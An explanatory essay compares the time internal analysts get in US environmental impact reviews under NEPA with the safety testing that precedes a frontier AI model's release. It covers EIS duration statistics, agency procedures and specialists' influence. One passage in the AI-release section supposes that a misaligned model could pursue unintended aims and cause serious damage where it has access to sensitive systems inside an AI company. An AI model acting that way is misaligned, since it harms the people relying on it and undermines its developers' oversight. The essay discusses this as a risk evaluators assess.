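# How much time internal reviewers get in environmental review and in AI model releases

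## How environmental reviews and AI releases reach a decision

US government agencies use environmental review, and AI companies use safety testing, to study the harms of a decision before making it. A federal agency that wants to approve a mine or a large timber sale asks its biologists, hydrologists and other specialists what the project would do to land, water and wildlife. A company that wants to release an AI model asks its safety evaluators how people could misuse the model and how it might misbehave. These employees are internal analysts, who study the harms of a proposed decision that someone else makes.

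An environmental impact statement often takes two to four years, while leading AI companies release new models every few months. These timescales are only a rough guide to what an analyst can achieve, because a finding matters only if it arrives while the decision-maker can still act on it. It is more useful to know at which points in each process a finding can still change the outcome, and how much time the analyst has before each one.

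### The steps of an environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) makes US federal agencies study environmental effects before they act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the vast majority of actions fall under a "categorical exclusion", which covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. These actions get only a brief check. If an action's effects are unknown or probably minor, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. Agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the most detailed study, when an action is likely to have significant effects.

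An EIS formally begins when the agency publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Researchers usually count the duration of an EIS from this date. By then the agency already has a proposal that somebody there wants, and some analysts may have helped to shape it. Under USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's rule for the Forest Service and its other agencies, officials should not determine that an internal proposal needs an EIS until the proposal is final and ready for specialists to review.

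Scoping comes next in the traditional sequence, which the Environmental Protection Agency's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process* outlines. The agency conducting the review and the public define the issues and alternatives that the study will cover. This is an easy time for an analyst to raise a problem. A fish biologist can ask the team to study a stream crossing, or suggest a road that avoids the stream, before anyone has put months of work into the original route.

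The team then writes a draft EIS, which describes the affected area and compares the effects of the proposed action and the alternatives. Other agencies and the public comment on it. Staff sort through the comments and do more analysis where necessary. Under USDA's rule, officials can respond by changing an alternative, adding a new one, improving the analysis, correcting a fact, or explaining briefly why nothing needs to change. The final EIS includes responses to the substantive comments. Finally, the agency states in a record of decision what it has decided, which alternatives it considered, and what it will do, if anything, to reduce and monitor the harm.

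In the Forest Service, according to the Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, a team of specialists from several disciplines conducts environmental reviews under a district ranger or forest supervisor. That manager is a line officer, an official in the agency's direct chain of command, and makes the decision, informed by the team's study. Contractors or the project's sponsor may write the documents, but the lead agency remains responsible for the content. NASA's *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?* explicitly separates the analysis from the decision. The analysis is one of several factors that decision-makers consider, and they announce their choice later, in the record of decision.

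### The minimum waits and what remains of them

For nearly five decades, government-wide regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises on NEPA, set minimum times for the last part of this process. The public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft EIS, and agencies generally had to wait at least 30 days after the final EIS before making a decision. The former text, which the legal database Casemine carries, also required, with few exceptions, at least 90 days between the draft and the decision, which could include the 30 days. During that time the document was public and the decision was still formally open, which was useful to an agency's own analysts as well as to outsiders.

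The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those rules, effective 11 April 2025. President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order on which the Council relied for its authority that January, and the Council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

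NEPA itself still requires agencies to ask for public comment in the notice of intent and to consult other agencies with relevant legal powers or expertise. It also sets a general limit of two years for an EIS, but this is a maximum and doesn't guarantee analysts any amount of time. The Council on Environmental Quality's *The NEPA Process* (2026), a one-page flowchart, shows no draft, comment period or wait between the notice of intent and the final decision. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Filing Guidance*, updated in May 2026, still includes the old numbers, but only as recommendations.

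What is left therefore depends on the agency:

- **Agriculture, including the Forest Service.** Scoping and a published draft are both optional, and the record of decision may appear in the same document as the EIS.
- **Interior.** Publishing a draft is at the bureau's discretion under the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) and the handbook that accompanies them. As JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* notes, bureaus need not seek public comment beyond the notice of intent.
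- **Energy.** The department has the same discretion over drafts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025), a law firm's table of old and new procedures.
- **The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.** It still requires a draft and a comment period, typically of 45 days, as Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154* reports.
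- **EPA.** In June 2026 it proposed making drafts of its own statements optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

Some officials still use the old schedule by choice. In April 2026 the Forest Service filed a draft EIS for the Twin Mountain II timber sale in Alaska. EPA's *Environmental Impact Statements; Notice of Availability* (2026) lists 8 June as the end of the draft's comment period, which is 45 days after the Friday when EPA's weekly list was due. This is only one sale, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

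The Forest Service also has a waiting period that does not depend on the Council's rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Project-Level Predecisional Administrative Review Process* (2013), the agency publishes a draft decision along with the final EIS. People and organisations that commented earlier then have 45 days to file an objection, or 30 days if the project is meant to reduce wildfire fuel under a 2003 law. A more senior official reviews the objection. The procedure gives little help to the agency's own analysts, because federal agencies may not object and federal employees may do so only as private citizens, off duty and without using information that the public cannot get. Western Water's *Forest Service proposal would shrink public comment windows* (2026) reported in February that the Forest Service had proposed shortening its objection periods and cutting public comment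 on an EIS from 45 days to 20. The 45-day objection period was still in force in July 2026.

### The steps of a frontier model release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic, a leading developer, described how it prepares such a model for release in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a system card, which is a developer's public account of a model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 in two forms: Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The steps below are Anthropic's, and other companies may arrange theirs differently.

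Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text and other data, which staff have filtered and classified, so that it learns patterns. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the company intends. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, so safety evaluators can start work before the model is finished. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and looks at trends during training as well as at the candidates for release. It also gives outside testers different versions, for example with and without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Comparing these versions helps distinguish what the model can do from what it will do when a user asks.

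Employees often use a model for the company's own work before its public release, and this use produces evidence about the model. Anthropic drew on extensive internal use when it judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers. But internal use is also a kind of deployment. One risk Anthropic assesses is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, will cause serious damage where people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. An AI company is such a place, so analysts need to report their findings on such harms before internal use begins, not just before the public launch.

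Evaluators check a model's safety by running automated tests, asking experts to attack the safeguards, and holding uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Most of the results in the Fable 5 card come from the final checkpoints. The testing window, which is the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release, is important because the tests that best match the released product have to fit inside it.

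Anthropic's specialists then write up their findings and ask colleagues for feedback. The material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final decision on how the new model affects the company's existing risk assessment. The company considers that decision and the outside testers' results when deciding whether to launch. It publishes the system card when it releases the model. Agencies that still publish a draft EIS do so before the decision, when outsiders can still take up an analyst's concern.

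### When a finding can still change the outcome

An environmental review leaves fewer options open as it goes on. During scoping, an analyst can still add a new alternative. After the draft, adding one means redoing part of the study, so a late finding is more likely to lead to a protective measure or a change to an existing alternative. USDA's rule forbids officials from committing resources before the final decision in a way that prejudices the choice, which should keep the options formally open even if officials privately prefer one. After the record of decision, new information can still require a supplementary study, but under Interior's procedures only if a major federal action remains to be taken.

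Early findings can change how an AI model is trained, but late ones tend to change what is added around it, such as instructions or filters. Anthropic's testers found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed most of this by editing the standing instructions that its consumer app gives the model, and left fixing the problem in training to future releases. Findings can also limit who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model of the same class only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said that general access to such abilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Fable 5 followed in June with new classifiers, automated filters that block requests on risky topics or pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized broad coverage over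 precision in these filters to launch sooner. Within days, it changed how one set of them behaved.

That last correction would be hard to match in a forest, because felled trees can't be put back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can adjust or withdraw it after launch, so an analyst can still influence it then, but too late to prevent any harm that came before the fix. These examples also come from the company's own launch documents, which are more likely to report findings that led to a change than findings that managers set aside.

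The old NEPA rules guaranteed about 90 days between the draft and the decision. Anthropic's description of its risk assessment gives the order of the steps but no number of days for any of them.

Time alone does not give an analyst power over the result. NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose harm, but not to choose the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A line officer may read that a road will damage a stream, state this in the record of decision and build the road anyway. Courts will not impose the analyst's preferred alternative either. *NEPA Without CEQ* explains that under the Supreme Court's 2025 NEPA ruling, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, judges may ask whether an agency addressed the consequences and feasible alternatives,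 but not whether its decision was correct.

An agency analyst's influence is therefore indirect. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, doubts that information alone changes the plans of an agency that does not care about the environment. In Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* he describes two other ways the law can change them. Agencies may redesign a project to do less damage so that they can avoid writing an EIS, though Biber adds that they may also drop useful work for the same reason, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk. Agencies must also hire people such as fisheries scientists to write the studies, and these people bring their own priorities into an organisation that engineers used to run.

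A safety evaluator's finding can have more formal force than this. Anthropic's policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and link them to protections. Its evaluators could not rule out that Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, so the company treated the model as past the threshold for such help and applied the matching safeguards. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the more serious threshold, for help with novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for its earlier models.

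## How long environmental impact statements take

The best figures on how long an EIS takes come from two reports. The first, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (2018), covers 1,161 statements and measures the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The mean was 4.5 years and the median was 3.6. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6.0.

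The second is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 statements. This time the staff measured the time up to the final EIS. For statements that agencies finished in 2024, the median time was 2.2 years, and 41 percent took two years or less.

Agencies' reviews got faster, but by much less than the drop from 4.5 years in the first report to 2.2 in the second suggests. A note in the Council's 2025 report gives figures on the old basis: the median time from notice to decision fell from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 in 2021–2024, and the mean fell from 4.5 to 3.8. The rest of the apparent drop arises because the 2.2-year figure is a median rather than a mean, uses an earlier end point and covers a single fast year.

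### Means, medians and end points

The mean is the sum of the durations divided by the number of reviews. The median is the duration of the middle review when the reviews are sorted from shortest to longest. If five reviews take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 years, the median is 3 years, but the mean is 5 years, which is longer than four of the five reviews took.

Real reviews have the same lopsided pattern. Of the 1,903 statements in the Council's 2025 report, agencies finished 118 within a year and another 424 within two, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. In the earlier dataset, the gap between the median of 3.6 years and the mean of 4.5 comes mostly from the quarter of reviews, roughly 290, that took more than six years. Two of those lasted 21 and 25 years, but removing both would lower the mean by only about 12 days.

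In 2025 the Council argued that the median better represents a typical EIS. The median is the better guide for a biologist who wants to know what to expect from the next assignment, but the mean is more useful to a manager who has to staff twenty reviews, because it accounts for the slow ones.

Each measure also suited the administration that published it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Report on Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)* (2020), a fact sheet for an update of the first report, opens with President Trump's 2017 goal of completing reviews of major infrastructure projects within two years. A mean of 4.5 years made that goal look urgent. The 2025 report came out a week before President Biden left office, and the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) presented the report's median of 2.4 years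 for 2021–2024 as an achievement. The mean from notice to decision for those years was 3.8 years.

The Council on Environmental Quality moved the end point to the final EIS because matters unrelated to the environmental study can delay a decision, and because NEPA's two-year limit runs to the final EIS. Its earlier advice to agencies (Council on Environmental Quality, 2012) described the review as ending with the record of decision, and the independent *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) still counts that way. The median gap between the final EIS and the record of decision is 2.8 months, and the mean is 5.3 months. Moving the end point also changes which reviews are counted, because 135 of the 1,903 final statements had no signed decision by the end of November 2024.

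Writers often quote these figures without naming the measure. Liscow's *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025) puts the average environmental review at over four years, while the summary on Brookings' web page for the same work puts the average EIS at over two years. Both can be true, and the first is probably the mean time to the decision and the second the median time to the final EIS.

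### Where the time goes

The Council's 2018 report divides the average review into three stages. Agencies spent 58 percent of the time getting from the notice of intent to the draft EIS, 32 percent getting from the draft to the final EIS, and 10 percent getting from there to the decision. For a review of 4.5 years, this works out as follows:

- 0.58 × 4.5 = about 2.6 years to the draft
- 0.32 × 4.5 = about 1.4 years from the draft to the final EIS
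- 0.10 × 4.5 = about 0.45 years, or five and a half months, from the final EIS to the decision

Analysts therefore have the most opportunity to change the proposal during the longest stage. The later stages, from the draft to the decision, took nearly 1.9 years on average. The old legal minimum was about 90 days, so it can't have been what limited most analysts' time.

Agencies' review times vary so much that few are close to the government-wide average. The table gives mean times in years for seven agencies, with the median for the whole review in the last column.

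| Agency | EISs | Notice to draft | Draft to final | Final to decision | Whole review, mean | Whole review, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Service | 276 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 3.35 | 2.92 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 128 | 2.45 | 1.40 | 0.52 | 4.41 | 3.83 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 114 | 4.04 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 7.30 | 6.85 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 89 | 4.24 | 1.21 | 0.68 | 6.13 | 5.16 |
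| National Park Service | 77 | 4.71 | 1.64 | 0.37 | 6.72 | 6.35 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 38 | 1.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 3.72 | 2.61 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 34 | 1.45 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 2.67 | 2.29 |

The Forest Service completed almost a quarter of the statements in the dataset. On average, it took a little over half as long as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and permits works in rivers, harbours and wetlands. The Corps took 2.8 years longer, and 2.4 of those years came before the draft. The Corps was slightly faster than the Forest Service from draft to final EIS. The Forest Service's median time from final EIS to decision was 0.10 years, so half of its decisions came within about five weeks of the final EIS.

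The Council suggests that such differences arise partly because a large infrastructure project may need permits from several agencies, while the agency that writes a land management plan largely controls it. This explanation fits the Forest Service but not the National Park Service, which also manages its own land and took 6.7 years on average.

Review time depends on the type of project as well as the agency. Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) found in *How Long Does It Take?* that almost two-thirds of the solar and wind projects they studied finished their formal NEPA review within one to two years, though some of the others took substantially longer.

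### What the totals leave out

All these counts start with the notice of intent, and agencies do very different amounts of work before they publish it. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, some first discuss scope internally, consult the main participants and collect environmental data. Others first require the applicant to supply much of the information. An agency can therefore shorten its official time by publishing the notice later, without finishing the project any sooner.

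In May 2024, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted TerraPower's application to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It published the notice of intent in June 2024 and the draft EIS a year later, about a month ahead of schedule and well below its earlier average of 1.69 years. But that year doesn't include any time TerraPower and the commission's staff spent on the project before the notice.

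The counts also include time when nobody was working. A review may stop because the applicant runs out of money, Congress changes its mind, a partner agency is late or the public objects. Agencies have not consistently announced these pauses, so the Council did not subtract them in either report. A six-year review might contain six years of fieldwork and analysis, or two years of work and a four-year gap. Readers cannot tell which from the published data, so the counts are only an upper limit on the time an analyst had to study the project.

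The 2018 figures leave out 108 statements that had not led to a decision. Those statements took an average of five years just to reach the final EIS. The figures also leave out the extra time for supplementary statements, which agencies issued for 130 actions between 2010 and 2017.

Both reports group statements by the year in which agencies finished them, which makes recent trends hard to read. If an agency finishes several ten-year-old reviews in one year, the median for that year may rise even though its new reviews are moving quickly. Both reports also omit reviews still under way, however old they are. The Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged that its figures would not reflect the full effect of recent reforms for several more years. It suggested using survival analysis to track all the statements begun in a given year, including the unfinished ones.

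The largest omission is NEPA decisions made without an EIS. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, who studied NEPA practice at the Forest Service, estimate that federal agencies make 50,000 NEPA decisions a year, about 1 percent of them with impact statements. They add that researchers know little about how long the other 99 percent take. The Council also uses the 99 percent figure, but bases it on partial evidence from a 2011 tally of economic stimulus projects and a Department of Transportation statement about its own reviews.

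The "two to four years" in the usual comparison applies only to full impact statements. Limited evidence suggests that environmental assessments and categorical exclusions take much less time. The Department of Transportation's environmental assessments took 9.6 months on average, according to figures that the Council on Environmental Quality cites. Those figures cover only assessments that both began and ended between 2021 and 2023, so they exclude any that took longer than three years. Categorical exclusions take days or weeks. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found that these exclusions made up 91 percent of energy-related reviews in a large federal dataset. A specialist who checks a small project under one of them may have about as much time as a safety tester at an AI company.

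### From a 12-month forecast to a four-year average

Environmental impact statements were already slow in the 1970s. The US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined 29 statements for major construction projects that four agencies completed in 1975 and 1976, and found that they took 31 months on average (about 2.6 years) (GAO 1977). The sample is too small and specialised to represent the whole government, but it is the closest thing to a baseline.

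The Council expected its new regulations, issued in 1978, to bring this down sharply. In its answers to common questions about NEPA, the Council on Environmental Quality (1981) told agencies that even large, complex energy projects would need only about 12 months for the entire EIS process. It expected environmental assessments to take no more than three months. It allowed that studies of whole programmes might take longer, as might projects that depended on difficult long-term planning or on data nobody had yet collected. The Council has since withdrawn this guidance.

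The Council forecast that, with deadlines, early scoping and better cooperation between agencies, an environmental impact statement would take twelve months. Only about 6 percent of the 1,903 statements completed between 2010 and 2024 took a year or less.

The first large count came much later. In *How Long Does It Take to Prepare an Environmental Impact Statement?*, deWitt and deWitt (2008) timed 2,095 final statements that agencies released from 1998 to 2006. Preparation took 3.4 years on average and ranged from 51 days to 18.4 years. Preparation times grew by an average of 37 days a year, or roughly ten months over the period, and most of the growth came before the draft. Agencies were not producing more statements than usual, so volume can't explain the slowdown. The deWitts concluded that attempts to streamline the process had either failed or not yet taken effect.

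A follow-up, *Preparation Times for Final Environmental Impact Statements* (2013), extended the series to 2010. Average preparation time peaked at 4.2 years in 2008. After 2006, the three largest producers of statements, the Forest Service, the Federal Highway Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers, generally became faster, while the other agencies together slowed by an average of 76 days a year. Large plans for managing whole forests and regions strongly affected some of the averages, so part of the change reflects which statements agencies finished each year.

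In the Federal Highway Administration's *Median Number of Months to Complete an Environmental Impact Statement* (2008, revised 2012), the median time from notice to decision falls from 72 months in 2002 to 55 in 2004, then rises to 84 in 2009 and ends at 79 in 2011. A few years of data can be misleading, since in 2004 the drop would have looked like the result of a successful reform.

The Council's averages include the decision stage, which has to be subtracted before comparing them with these older ones. The Council's mean of 4.5 years for 2010 to 2017 then becomes about four years to the final EIS, compared with the deWitts' 3.4 for 1998 to 2006. Reviews therefore grew longer for at least a decade and have since become shorter, though the mean for 2021 to 2024 was probably no lower than it had been around 2000.

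### Why reviews take so long

In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, a November 2026 review of the evidence on NEPA and related laws, the law professor Nicholas Bagley concludes that most of the costs of federal permitting come from precautions against losing in court (Bagley 2026). These laws tell agencies to consider effects and consult people but don't say how much is enough, so an agency can always study one more alternative or ask one more expert. Many people have the right to sue, and the "arbitrary and capricious" test for agency conduct is loose enough that nobody can be sure how a judge will apply it. Agencies and developers therefore do more than they otherwise would to protect themselves.

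On this view, the prospect of a lawsuit can slow a project even if nobody sues, because an agency that expects one may write a longer EIS. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"*, which summarizes a review of more than 40 studies and reports, raises a common objection, that nobody challenges the overwhelming majority of NEPA reviews in court. But most of those reviews are short checks on minor actions, and Bagley is writing about major infrastructure, where he considers litigation routine.

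Bagley finds strong evidence that permitting substantially hinders construction, but no reliable estimate of how much. Projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and no dataset includes the projects that developers never proposed. Officials might also still do much of the same work if Congress repealed the laws. Bagley considers the costs of several laws together and does not estimate how many months of a typical EIS go into defending it.

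A review by the Center for Progressive Reform instead attributes most delays to tight budgets, slow communication and poor coordination between authorities. It quotes a 2011 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the cause of delay lay outside the NEPA process 68 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the agency. It also cites a study of Forest Service projects in which assessments and impact statements took up about one-fifth of the total planned implementation time. In those projects, other steps took longer than the review, but that doesn't explain why the review itself takes years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), a commentary on a permitting bill, also treats money for agency staff as key to doing the work well.

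Some of the time is spent on studies and reviews that other laws require. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that most agencies use NEPA as an "umbrella" to coordinate this work. If a project might harm an endangered species, for example, the agency must consult federal wildlife officials, and the EIS may have to wait for the result. Disagreements between agencies can also add time. In 1994 GAO reported that most of the highway projects it examined had taken two to eight years to get through environmental review and permitting, and that differences between the agencies' missions had left some disputes unresolved.

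The figures on duration do not settle the argument. The deWitts found most of the growth before the draft, which is when agencies that feared the courts would add studies and when a team with too few hydrologists would fall behind. Fear of litigation is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between agencies, since the Forest Service faces the same law and courts as the Corps and finishes years earlier. Bagley gives the most convincing explanation of why agencies write so much. Staffing, pauses and other laws probably explain much of the waiting, but no one has yet measured how much time each adds.

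Time that specialists spend making a document defensible in court may do nothing to improve the project. A long review can also finish too late to be useful. In 11 of the 29 cases that GAO examined in 1977, agencies went ahead with planning, design or construction decisions before they had finished the EIS. GAO warned that writing a statement so late can become a perfunctory task that does little to help decision-makers.

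## How review time gave agency analysts influence, and when it did not

GAO found 11 cases in which agencies made planning or construction decisions before finishing the EIS, so a long review did not help the analysts. But other analysts in the same decade did change projects. The political scientist Serge Taylor set out to explain how in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. NEPA does not require agencies to avoid harm, so it was unclear why managers who had spent their careers selling timber or building dams would act on the results of a review.

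In Taylor's explanation, environmental specialists inside the agencies and outsiders who could challenge a project made each other more effective. Agencies had to hire the specialists to write the statements, and these specialists had access and knowledge but little authority. Environmental groups, other agencies and judges could make trouble for a project but knew much less about it, and the published statements gave them enough information to challenge it.

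### Why the analysts started out weak

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, gives a general reason why agencies neglect some of their legal duties. An agency with several goals tends to do badly on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. The Forest Service can count the timber it sells each year, but counting the owls in a forest is much harder, and working out how far the agency is responsible for a decline is harder still.

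Recruitment made this worse. In the 1950s, more than 90 percent of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters, and the service trained them to see timber production as the agency's main purpose. *Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews 1976) called the Army Corps "fundamentally an engineering agency". After NEPA took effect in 1970, most agencies at first said that it did not apply to most of their programmes, or that administrative staff could write the environmental impact statement as a finishing touch before final approval.

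The courts rejected this view. One early ruling, summarized in *Major NEPA Cases*, held that NEPA made environmental protection part of every federal agency's mandate. Agencies then needed people who could write a statement that would survive a lawsuit, and foresters and engineers could not do it alone. Taylor found that both the Forest Service and the Corps were already adding environmental specialists and that NEPA sped this up. He considered the specialists' arrival the greatest success of the EIS process.

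### Four ways to influence a project

A specialist in either agency could use a review to influence a project in four main ways. The steps of an EIS give a rough idea of how long each takes.

Analysts need the least time to influence a project if they join before the team has settled on its alternatives. Taylor found that the EIS process tended to produce environmental benefits where they interfered least with a project's other goals, and such changes are easiest to find at the start. A biologist who knows where an owl nests can ask the team to exclude the nest from a timber sale on the first map. This may take an afternoon if someone has already surveyed the area, or a breeding season or more if nobody has. The biologist has to make the request before the notice of intent or during scoping, which depends on somebody inviting them to the meeting.

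Once the team is writing, the specialist can bargain over successive drafts. The project's staff want the document to report minor effects, and the specialist writes the section that describes them. If the staff agree to move a road, the specialist can honestly report less damage. This takes months, because each side needs time to redo its work and read the other's. Most of the bargaining happens between the notice of intent and the draft EIS, a period that averaged 1.8 years at the Forest Service in 2010–2017. The two sides can bargain again between the draft and the final EIS. The bargaining only works if the specialist can refuse to describe the effects as minor when they aren't.

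Outside comment helps a specialist who has lost an argument inside the agency. Taylor argued that publishing the analysis let outside groups mobilize and put political pressure on the agency. A state wildlife department may read the draft and raise the same concern as the agency's own biologist, and the line officer then has to answer it in writing. This requires time for the comment period, formerly at least 45 days, and in practice some months more for staff to revise the analysis. It also requires the agency to publish a draft, a step that is now often optional.

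Finally, the specialist can pressure the project's staff by raising the prospect of delay. Even a polite warning from a biologist that a court will find the wildlife section inadequate threatens the schedule. Giving the warning takes the biologist little time. It works best late in the review, when a funding year or building season is about to end, and only if there is a credible chance that someone outside the agency will sue.

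A manager who wants to save money will give in to such a threat only if the change costs less than the expected cost of ignoring the objection. Suppose that a year's delay would cost a project $1 million and that an unresolved objection raises the chance of that delay by 30 percentage points. Ignoring the objection then has an expected cost of 0.30 × $1 million = $300,000. The manager will move a road to resolve the objection if moving it would cost $200,000, but not if it would cost $2 million. This is consistent with Taylor's finding that most of the changes were ones the project could easily absorb.

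### What specialists and line officers want from a review

Stern, Predmore and colleagues asked Forest Service employees what they thought the reviews were for (*The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act*, 2010). In May 2008, they invited 6,277 people who worked on NEPA to take an online survey, and 3,321 completed it. The main groups were 1,948 specialists and team leaders who carried out the reviews and 355 line officers who made the decisions. The researchers then held five focus groups with advisory staff to help explain differences in the responses.

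Respondents rated possible measures of a successful review from 1 (not important) to 7 (critical). The table gives the average ratings for five of the 18 measures.

| Measure of success | Specialists and team leaders | Line officers |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of the environmental analysis | 6.05 | 6.27 |
| The project goes ahead | 5.69 | 6.16 |
| The process finishes on time | 5.03 | 5.30 |
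| The decision minimizes environmental harm | 5.75 | 5.46 |
| No lawsuits or appeals | 4.16 | 3.58 |

Specialists and line officers both ranked disclosure first among the 18 measures. Specialists ranked minimizing environmental harm third, while line officers ranked it ninth. When respondents could choose up to three measures, 38 percent of specialists chose minimizing harm, compared with 24 percent of line officers. These differences are real but not large, and opinions varied widely within each group.

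The results support Taylor's claim that the reviews brought people with different priorities into the agency. They also help explain why delay worries line officers. Their superiors judge them by measurable results, such as the volume of timber harvested or the miles of stream restored, and a late review puts those targets at risk. Specialists cared more than line officers about avoiding lawsuits and appeals, which is harder to reconcile with Taylor's account, in which specialists gain influence from the threat of them. Perhaps the specialists expected to have to redo the work.

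Stern and colleagues measured opinions about what a review should achieve, not whether analysts had changed any decisions. Some written comments suggest that analysts often had not. One respondent recalled only a "handful" of line officers in a 30-year career who really used the process to improve their decisions, and said that most saw it as something to "get through". Another warned against pressing specialists to reach a particular conclusion about a project's effects. But line officers rated improving the final decision as a purpose of NEPA slightly higher than specialists did (5.31 against 5.05), which suggests that they did not see the reviews only as paperwork.

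Not all specialists use NEPA to seek influence. *What Do Forest Service Employees Think About NEPA?* (2021), a blog post by someone who had worked on these reviews, describes some who see it as a way to influence decisions and others who resent writing dull documents when they could be in the field. Much also depends on local managers. In *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act processes across federal land management agencies* (2009), Stern and Mortimer examined four agencies, including the two Taylor studied, and found that staff at every level had broad discretion over how to carry out a review. A biologist might therefore join a project at the start in one district but see only a finished proposal in another.

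### Where the analysts sit in the agency

An analyst's position in the agency affects both when a project team asks for advice and how freely the analyst can give it. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 16 people who worked on environmental impact assessment and 16 who worked on cost-benefit analysis. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. He found that analysts who were more independent of decision-makers could more easily challenge the option their agency preferred. But they joined the process later, and their independence could limit their long-term effect on the agency's culture.

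The trade-off makes it hard to use all four kinds of influence at once. A fish biologist on a district ranger's team may hear about a timber sale while it is still an idea, but the ranger may also influence the biologist's next assignment. A biologist in a separate review office can object without that worry, but may not see the sale until the map is finished. Shapiro found that analysts clearly preferred independence, even though it could mean seeing projects later. Their preference doesn't prove that independence does more for the environment, because independence also makes an analyst's job more comfortable.

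Biber cites a 1979 study by Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber, who found that the Corps often placed its environmental staff in isolated units with little or no effect on its overall priorities. These units existed mainly to make sure that development projects succeeded. Biber warns that such staff may only be "tinkering at the margins" of harmful projects and writing justifications for decisions managers have already made. An agency that pays contractors to write its statements may not even gain employees with a different outlook.

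Scholars disagree about how much the Corps changed. Andrews concluded in 1976 that NEPA had directly caused few substantive changes in the water projects that the Corps and the Soil Conservation Service proposed. Taylor found in 1984 that the Corps had gradually built environmental analysis into its work and had improved its environmental decisions, although he too questioned whether the procedures had ultimately made those decisions better. The difference in dates may explain some of the disagreement, because new employees need time to gain experience and allies.

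### The Forest Service after twenty years

Stark Ackerman, a lawyer who had worked for the agency for ten years, describes the same changes in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (1990), drawing on his own experience and on conversations with others involved. By 1990, wildlife biologists, geologists, archaeologists, sociologists and other specialists worked alongside the foresters. The agency had mostly stopped writing a separate plan for each resource and instead wrote one coordinated plan for a whole forest. Ackerman thought the new staff had improved both the analysis behind decisions and the records of that analysis, partly because they expected challenges.

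He was much less sure that the decisions themselves had changed. Many, he wrote, were small adjustments to existing plans and probably not very different from what the agency would have decided without NEPA. It is also hard to separate NEPA's effects from those of the National Forest Management Act of 1976, which required the agency to write a plan for every national forest and to follow NEPA's procedures in doing so.

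Analysts also had little say over some of the most important choices. According to Ackerman, Congress in practice set a forest's annual timber sales when it approved the agency's budget, often under the influence of members from timber-producing states. The forest plan only appeared to set them. A biologist could spend years studying the effects of one sale level and then see Congress fund another. The agency's planning software also favoured timber. It searched for the best mix of uses but could only analyse resources that planners could express in numbers, so timber easily counted for more than scenery or wildlife.

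Biber reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of studies. In the short run, NEPA seems to work well at making small improvements to decisions an agency has already made. It is less likely to change an agency's plans and priorities, where the environmental gains would be largest but the agency would have to give up the most. He adds that NEPA has worked much better where Congress, the courts or the public were already pressing the agency to change.

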